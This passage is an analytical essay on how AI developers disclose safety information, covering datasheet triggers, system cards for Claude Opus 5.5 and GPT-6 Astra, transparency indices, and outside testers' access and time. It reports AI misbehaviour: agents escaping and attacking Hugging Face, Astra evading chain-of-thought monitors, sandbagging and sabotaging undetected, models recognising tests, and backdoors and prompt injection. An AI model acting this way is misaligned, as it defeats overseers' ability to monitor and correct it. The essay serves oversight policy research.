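A bigger problem is that the Forum's tiers can change with an evaluation's result. If a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts want it to publish more of the evidence. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for each evaluation on its own, but the public would then learn most about the least dangerous models. A fixed public minimum would reduce the problem. It could include the number of attempts, the testers' access and the time they had, which are rarely hazardous to publish, whatever the result.

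The company still decides what counts as hazardous or secret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows redactions for legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. The contents page of its February 2026 Risk Report, the first under version 3 of the policy, lists one item only as "Appendix redacted", so readers know the appendix exists but can't judge it.

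An outside reviewer can check more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report under review, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can largely automate AI research. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, requests it, and that review may be private. A full outside review of a report on a model with dangerous biological knowledge might therefore depend on the Trust's request.

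The forum post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological ("CB") risks relied largely on subjective evidence, and that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public material. The reviewers wanted an outside body to see all the data and publish its conclusions, as SecureBio had done for a recent Anthropic Risk Report.

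### During training

Belfield proposes that companies disclose information before a large training run begins, including the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data, the capability they expect, and their plan for monitoring the model during training. Companies would also name the outside evaluators and say how many weeks the evaluators would have.

Governments could check these items against one another. Developers can roughly predict a model's capability from the amount of computing power and data they use. If a company reported a very large training run but expected only a small improvement, officials could ask why. Once the model was finished, anyone could compare the weeks of access the company promised evaluators with the weeks they got.

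Companies may object that giving notice before training helps rivals and adds paperwork. Belfield replies that companies already hold the information, that writing it down costs little next to the training run, and that they can give the most sensitive parts to governments alone. Another concern is that naming the data centre would help attackers. Belfield doubts that secrecy would protect the largest sites for long, since people can often identify their power supplies from satellite data. A notice before training contains forecasts and plans, and it can't replace a datasheet because nobody has tested the model yet.

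### Before internal deployment

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for acting before staff use a model widely, because a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developers did not intend, including by sabotaging their research. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, which mainly endanger buyers and others on the road, but METR compares powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone makes a product from them.

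One reply is that companies will strongly resist publishing details of models they have not announced. A deadline before internal use could also make companies rush earlier, and the start of internal use is hard to pin down if staff try out checkpoints throughout training. METR accepts that secrecy provides some security, since thieves may not look for a model they have never heard of. But it asks companies, at minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. A company could run these tests, show the results to a government body and publish them later.

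### At public release

Developers already test models and publish system cards at release, so a rule tied to release would fit their existing work. It would also give customers the information when they are deciding whether to use the model. Developers would have a strong reason to finish the document because they want to launch.

That pressure is also the main argument against this trigger. Launches are complicated and rushed, so safety staff may produce a weak document to avoid delaying a product. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testers and reviewers often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. A release rule may also encourage people to treat unreleased models as safe. If the safety work is demanding enough, a company might even avoid it by keeping a powerful model for internal use.

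One argument for requiring the datasheet at release is that a rushed document is better than one the company keeps postponing. A regulator can block a launch until the datasheet is complete, but missing a quarterly deadline does not by itself stop anything. The best compromise may be a short datasheet at release, with the basic facts and test results, followed by a longer analysis some weeks later.

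### On a fixed calendar

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from the system cards for new models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August 2026 report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so a rule that requires disclosure only when a model is released would not have required the company to publish anything about it.

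The disadvantage is delay, because Anthropic may stop collecting facts up to 30 days before it publishes. The August report, for example, covered events only up to 15 July. With reports six months apart, the public could wait about seven months to read about an event that happened just after the cut-off, and the average wait would be about four months. Quarterly reports would cut the longest wait to about four months and the average to about two and a half. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

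Reporting on a fixed schedule works if findings about the last model still apply, at least in part, to the next one. That is a reasonable assumption if progress is gradual and the safeguards are strong enough for models several months ahead. If AI begins to speed up its own development, companies would need to report more often. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic makes that determination itself, so a slow internal review would delay the deadline.

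The case of OpenAI's agents, which escaped in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, allows a rough comparison of the four triggers. A notice before training would have described OpenAI's monitoring plans but not the escape. A rule about internal deployment might not have applied to a model still in training, and a release rule would not have covered the main model. A quarterly report published on 30 June, covering events to the end of May, could have described the escape less than two weeks before the attack, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the escape as worth reporting.

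### When a change requires a new datasheet

A reasonable rule would require the company to update the datasheet when a change makes a statement in it false or could alter a test result the company relied on. The company could record smaller changes in the log, since customers would soon stop reading datasheets if every adjustment produced a new one.

Whether an updated model needs new tests can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose a rule requires new tests after a 10-point rise on a capability test, and each of four updates raises the score by 3 points. A company that compares each version with the one before would never have to repeat the full tests. If it compared each version with the last one it had fully tested, it would have to repeat them after the fourth update, when the total rise reaches 12 points. Anthropic's policy uses the safer kind of baseline, since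 it compares a newly deployed model with all those whose risks the company has already analysed in public.

New tools can make it necessary to update the datasheet even if the model's files stay the same. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that an agent combined with specialist biology software may have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each separately. A developer that adds such software to its product should therefore test the combination. It can't test every tool that customers might add, but the datasheet can list the tools that testers used, so that customers know when their setup goes beyond what was tested.

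A new safeguard usually reduces risk, but it may fail in some places, and the earlier test results no longer describe the product. A log entry is enough if the company only adds protection. If it uses the new safeguard to justify removing an old one or releasing a more capable model, it should repeat the attacks and publish a new datasheet.

Companies should also have to report safeguards that turn out not to be running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report. An update rule that covered only changes to the model would have missed it, because the fault was in where the filters ran.

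### Fixed fields or free-form argument

Developers, researchers and regulators have not settled whether a datasheet should be a form or an argument. A form lets readers see what is missing and compare companies. McCaslin and colleagues had five people use a draft of their standard to score two real model reports, then clarified the wording so that different reviewers would usually reach similar conclusions. They also expect a clear checklist to save time for staff rushing to finish a report.

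*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* supports the case for comparable fields. In it, the research organisation Epoch AI found that fixed question-and-answer tests were the only biological evaluations that readers could easily compare numerically across companies and over time. For the other kinds, companies published too little for readers to tell what the results meant. In the model cards Epoch AI reviewed, fixed tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

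But a form can encourage companies to run the tests that are easiest to report, and it can miss dangers that its designers did not foresee. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues covers only chemistry and biology tests, so a company could have met all 28 criteria without mentioning that its agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store. In a free-form argument, the company has to explain why it believes the model is safe, whatever the danger is. The evidence can also change as models improve. A company might at first argue that its model is too weak to sabotage research, and later have to show that its monitoring would catch an attempt.

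Anthropic now favours this approach. Its current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe and relies less on its AI Safety Levels, an earlier scheme that matched capability levels to fixed protections. The company says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which protections will be enough. It admits that under this approach one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

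A datasheet could record facts, such as the model version and testing time, in fixed fields and support its conclusion with an argument. Fixed fields would make the facts comparable, but someone would still have to decide whether the argument was good enough. Anthropic wants third parties to make that decision for all frontier developers, but acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures even for outside reviews of its own reports.

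## What developers publish now

Some developers already combine recorded facts and arguments in system cards that can exceed a hundred pages. Others publish a technical report that doesn't mention safety tests, or release a model with no report. Anthropic and OpenAI are among those that publish the most, and each released a major model in September 2026.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, the same day as the model. It opens with a summary of the company's conclusions about weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, misuse and the model's behaviour as an agent.

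Readers can easily find out whether Anthropic thinks Opus 5.5 has reached one of its danger thresholds. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Opus 5.5 shares several of the weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Anthropic's top model, below CB-2. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

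The summary also includes unflattering results. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, when users asked about biological weapons, but worse when they asked for help with surveillance or influence operations. A customer who plans to use the model with people's location data would know from this to add their own checks.

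The conclusion about AI research is harder to judge. Anthropic writes that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR did some of that testing over ten business days, but METR (2026) explains that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, since METR did ask whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. But someone who read only the summary could easily think that METR had checked the threshold. Reviewing the card for the earlier Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative and that the company was "going on vibes".

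Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers did not intend, as low, and refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. The report's contents page lists the argument's eight claims and a separate section for models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2. Because the report was written before Opus 5.5 was released, anyone checking that model's rating has to work out how far the argument still applies.

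New tests of the model help with this, up to a point. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because many agents in the attack on Hugging Face had tasks they could not complete. In one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). But Anthropic also acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being tested, as Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports. Better behaviour and better recognition of tests could each account for some of the reduction, and the percentage does not show how much.

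### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published two documents when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points in about two pages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with nearly the same points and then gives the evidence at length.

In the overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also describes how it tightened security for its internal use of the model, a detail many release documents would have left out.

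The overview also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treated this as more consequential than the model's performance gains. A bank using Astra could reasonably decide not to rely on the model's written reasoning as its only warning of trouble.

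But the overview has very few numbers. OpenAI uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times in it, and the only test with any figures is a simulation of internal coding tasks. The overview leaves out how often Astra got past the monitors, who the outside testers were and how long they had.

The full card answers some of these questions much better. One test covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one attack in 480 still worked. For another set of attacks, OpenAI says it switched off the production safeguards and took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to generate training data. The second detail helps readers judge whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks or only the kind it trained on. OpenAI also gives results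 for attackers who try several times, and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails.

The section on training data is much less detailed. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A hospital that wanted to know whether the data included medical records would learn almost nothing from this. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so the Astra card and an older model's own card may give different scores for what looks like the same product.

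### Corrections after release

System cards can contain errors, and both companies now keep a log of changes. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. It corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because the earlier tests had used the wrong settings. It also expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The full card's opening summary directs readers to those limits, but the separate overview, which more people will probably read, does not.

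Anthropic made a more awkward correction in November 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had originally stated that the company trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, when it had also used the public test portion. The mistake did not invalidate the reported scores, which came from a third, semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training. Without the log, a researcher who had read the first version would have had no reason to reread it.

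### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, in what it considered a preview, and published the first model card about three weeks later. Future of Life Institute quotes Google's promise to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and that report followed in June. Google had some reason to wait, because a preview model may change before the final release. But the public, including anyone seeking help with a weapon, could already use the model in March. Google published a model card with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025.

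OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it did not need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. A month later, OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1. The page covers harmful content, jailbreaks, false statements and whether models follow the right instructions, which is useful but much narrower than a full card. OpenAI's explanation also shows a weakness in any rule that applies only to frontier models, since a developer can avoid the rule by deciding that a model is not one. OpenAI has since handled related models differently, adding an appendix about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026.

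DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, has published much less about safety. Its original 22-page report on R1, released in January 2025, contained no safety evaluations. The version published in *Nature* that September, after peer review, included some. In December, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a report that mentioned no safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

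In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek compares the model with the leading American ones but doesn't say whether it tested the model's ability to help someone make a weapon. As Transformer points out, DeepSeek may have run such tests and kept the results private. Transformer also thinks V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, so if DeepSeek skipped the tests, that may have done no harm. But DeepSeek can't recall a downloadable model, so it would need to find out before release whether a later version had crossed a danger threshold.

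### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These cases don't show whether companies in general are becoming more open. The best long-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point questions about their flagship models. Thirty-four questions cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and electricity; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it.

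The researchers asked 13 companies to submit their own transparency reports, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers collected the public information themselves. They also discussed the companies' practices with them and encouraged them to disclose more.

The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that produces the index, shows how strict the scoring is. For the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI earned only one point on the first 29 questions, which cover data and computing. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It earned none for writing that its data came from the public internet, partner companies, users, human trainers and researchers, because the scorers could not tell exactly how it had acquired the data. OpenAI describes its data even more vaguely in the Astra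 card.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Without IBM, the 2025 average would have been about 36.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, that had never taken part. But several companies in both editions also lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. New entrants can't explain those losses, although harder questions might. Some companies also clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not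 in 2025.

On safety, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish some test results but often explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on a test's questions may have memorized the answers, so its score may be a poor measure of its skill.

The total score is a poor guide to the quality of a safety document. The two groups of questions about risks and safeguards account for only ten points. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk evaluations. DeepSeek scored 32, three points below OpenAI, in the same year that it released V3.2 with a report that did not mention safety tests. The index also gives points for disclosure regardless of content, so a company can earn the point for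 the question on how it treats the workers who produce its training data by disclosing that it does not know.

Wan and colleagues also report that companies that write their own transparency reports and engage more with the researchers score considerably higher. They interpret the middling scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as a sign that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one. If they are right, publishing the ranking may stop a company from disclosing almost nothing, but it probably won't get the largest companies to disclose much more than their rivals.

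### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes an index focused on safety. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence about each company and awards grades from A to F. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and DeepSeek got an F. In December 2025, the top grade was still C+, and DeepSeek had risen to a D. The grades cover much more than documents, including governance and plans for controlling very capable AI.

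Part of the July edition compares the documents directly. The table below gives the Future of Life Institute's page counts for seven models, including GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. "Severe risks" covers dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

| Model | Main document | Pages on tests for severe risks | Pages on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 122 pages, shared with Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 2 |
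| OpenAI o3 | 31.5 pages, shared with o4-mini | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | 1 | None listed |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 pages | None | None listed |
| GLM-4 | 12.5 pages | None | None listed |
| Grok 3 | No card found | None | None listed |

The differences are large enough to be meaningful, but a longer card is not always more useful. OpenAI's card was about a quarter as long as Anthropic's but had more than twice as many pages on outside tests. Google's card was shorter still, but Google had also published some of its tests, including its tests of whether a model can evade oversight. Outside researchers can run those published tests on other models, which they cannot do with a private test, however long its description. Google's tests covered Gemini's ability to evade oversight but not its inclination to do so.

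In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi, who had read Anthropic's recent cards, called OpenAI's shorter card for that model "stingy". The blogger also criticised one of Anthropic's long cards, complaining that the company was "going on vibes", a problem that, unlike stinginess, can't be detected by counting pages.

### Absent, thin and uncheckable documents

A company can fail its readers in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy: it can publish no document, leave out the detail they need, or make claims that nobody outside the company can check.

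The Future of Life Institute found no model card for Grok 3, and xAI's announcement of the model reported no safety evaluations. xAI published a card for its next model, Grok 4, in August 2025, more than a month after releasing the model. A rule that made publishing a card a condition of release would address this failure, and anyone could check whether a company had complied.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 says that Meta evaluated whether the model could automate cyberattacks and find and exploit security flaws. It gives no numbers and doesn't describe the tests further, so readers can't tell what Meta found. Required fields for the method and results, like those in the STREAM standard for chemistry and biology, would make such an omission obvious.

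In its overview of Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation in which it ran the model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That may well be true, but OpenAI also acknowledges in the overview that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags came from monitors that read this reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour the monitors missed.

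OpenAI could make the claim clearer by publishing the number of flags for each model and explaining what triggered them. Outsiders still could not tell whether Astra behaved better or only hid more bad behavior, because they cannot rerun OpenAI's internal tasks. To find out, an independent reviewer would need to examine what Astra did in a sample of those tasks, including tasks that raised no flag.

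## What outside testers need: model access, information and time

An outsider checking OpenAI's claim about Astra's coding tasks would need access to the model, internal records and enough time to read them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides outside testers' needs into access to the model, information about it and time. A developer can provide one of these generously while restricting the others.

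### Access to the model

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of model access. Besides inputs and outputs, their definition of black-box access includes helpful-only models, checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch off classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

With grey-box access, testers can also see part of the model's internals and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. They can read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word). With these, testers can detect a rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a harmful answer is four tokens long and the model gives each token a 10% chance after the ones before it. The whole answer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and testers can work this out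 from a single run. But the method covers only the wordings they think to check, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

Grey-box testers can also see how the classifiers responded. Testers who see only the outputs may not know whether a classifier blocked a request or the model refused it. If testers can see that the classifier nearly let the request through, they know a small change of wording is worth trying.

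White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output). Testers can use gradients to search systematically for an attack instead of guessing at wordings. They can also alter the activations to see whether the model shows an ability that no prompt brought out, or look for internal patterns associated with lying.

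Other researchers use these labels differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with grey-box access has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed model but no access to its internals. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model would have this kind of access. The label alone is therefore too ambiguous for a datasheet.

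### Whether black-box access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need white-box access and information about training and safeguards, as well as a model's inputs and outputs. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choices reflect their own assumptions. Without knowing how the developer built the model, they may also misjudge what caused a response. Black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A model with a backdoor could behave well on a million prompts and misbehave only when a prompt contains a phrase known to the attacker.

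*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access and treats it as the necessary minimum. Black-box testers examine the actual system, can use the same method on models of any design, and can easily repeat their queries. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. These advantages are real, and they are compatible with the argument from Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which looks too strong now that some models can recognise a test.

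Later research mostly supports Casper and colleagues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that output-only testing misses risks. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. But those experiments used models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

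That may be changing. Goodfire, one of the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish what it discovers. Its findings should give some idea of whether white-box methods also have an advantage on closed models.

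### Helpful-only models, reasoning text and checkpoints

Testers ask for helpful-only models because a refusal hides what a model can do, as it did when gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts used a helpful-only model to test their own scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. If the model had refused at the first step, the experts could not have judged its help with later steps.

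Reasoning text helps testers work out why a model failed. A wrong answer to a chemistry question looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly because it has detected a test). OpenAI gave several outside groups direct access to its models' reasoning and acknowledged that some sandbagging might be visible only there. This evidence is weaker for a model like Astra, which reveals less in its reasoning.

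Testers need several checkpoints because developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5 and the final release candidates. With both, testers can check whether an early finding still applies to the product and see when a behaviour changed. If an early checkpoint cheats on impossible tasks and a later one doesn't, testers can ask what training happened in between and whether the model stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

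### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of non-public information that help testers: the training data, the settings and tools the model will run with, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards.

Information about training data helps testers decide where to look. If a developer removed papers on dangerous viruses from the data but estimates that its filter missed more of them in some languages than in others, testers can start with questions in the languages where the filter did worst. Testers also benefit from seeing the system prompt, since a model may fail to answer a dangerous question only because its standing instructions forbid the topic.

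Developers can share their own test results in more or less detail. Some only confirm that their results agree with the testers' findings. OpenAI gave METR this kind of attestation, which takes little effort to provide but which METR could not check. If a developer instead hands over full reports and red-teaming transcripts, testers can see whether a low score is due to a weak model or a weak test.

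Details of the safeguards, such as a list of attacks that have worked, let testers focus on weak points. Because a leak would help attackers too, Charnock and colleagues suggest showing this material to testers under monitored conditions for a limited time.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, designed around the EU code's requirement of "appropriate" access. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

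| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only models, checkpoints, reasoning text and optional classifiers | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and classifier responses | Adds all internals, custom training objectives and direct tests of the classifiers |
| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool configurations and detailed internal test methods | Adds data breakdown, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
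| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What testers can find | Obvious vulnerabilities, and abilities that refusals hide | Abilities that emerge only with further training, and weak points in safeguards | Hidden behaviours and sandbagging that prompts miss |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

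Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. Developers have already provided several parts of it at some point, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over some sampling settings. But companies seldom report going beyond black-box access. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that the deepest access it gave outsiders for GPT-5 was to a helpful-only or base model, and xAI reported the same for Grok 4. Google DeepMind reported that its deepest access was to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. All three count as black-box access in this scheme.

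Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. However, they place the raw reasoning text and the system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place both in AL1. A company that withholds the reasoning text could therefore correctly claim to offer AL1 access under the RUSI report's definition, but not under Charnock and colleagues' definition.

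More access, information or time only partly makes up for a lack of the others. Access to log-probabilities can save time, because testers need fewer samples to reach the same precision. But testers with only black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor, even if the developer gave them the whole training dataset. Similarly, testers who have three days to read thousands of pages of documents will make little use of them.

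### How long testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, has the most detailed list of testing periods, with quotations from developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research. The blogger spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The table shows a selection from the list.

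| Model and release date | Outside testers | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Expert red-teamers | Recruitment began in August 2022; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | From early March, about two and a half months before release |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
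| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access from 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
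| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April |

Other sources support some of these figures. Charnock and colleagues also give one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous access for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. For o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which match if OpenAI counted working days.

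Testing periods of about a week were common in 2025 and early 2026, well short of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues require even for AL1. The table doesn't firmly establish that testing shrank from seven months to a few days. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment, and nobody has published how long any expert could use the model. The early entries also describe red-teamers, while most of the later ones describe organisations running evaluations. METR's periods sometimes fell but also rose, as from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5.

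Some testers may have had longer. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither named its testers, so outsiders can't check the claims. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards had no release deadline, because OpenAI set it up as a continuing collaboration. A continuing collaboration saves testers from relearning the system for every model.

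Testers with less than about three weeks can run existing tests and look for obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Under the November agreement with OpenAI, a six-person Apollo team will have four months.

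Longer testing delays a release, and testers may also end up studying a version that nobody will use, because developers may change the model substantially during the 20 days. Giving testers the later checkpoints reduces this problem, though they then have to repeat some of the work.

The Hugging Face investigation was short of model access, information and time. The investigators could not query the main model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site, though OpenAI had at first offered only two. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

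### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries

Longer tests are more likely to reveal rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 queries on average, and a tester sends 500 queries a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer after n queries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

After 7 days (3,500 queries): 1 − 0.9999^3,500 ≈ 30%

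After 20 days (10,000 queries): 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

A tester with one week would therefore miss the failure about 70% of the time. Even with 20 days, they would miss it more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it would require about 30,000 queries, or 60 days at this rate. If the released product received 10 million similar queries a day, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

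The tester could also send more queries each day. At 5,000 a day, one week would give a 97% chance of seeing the failure, so a limit on queries can matter as much as a deadline. Google DeepMind and xAI reported that outside testers had higher query limits than customers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its testers had no limits.

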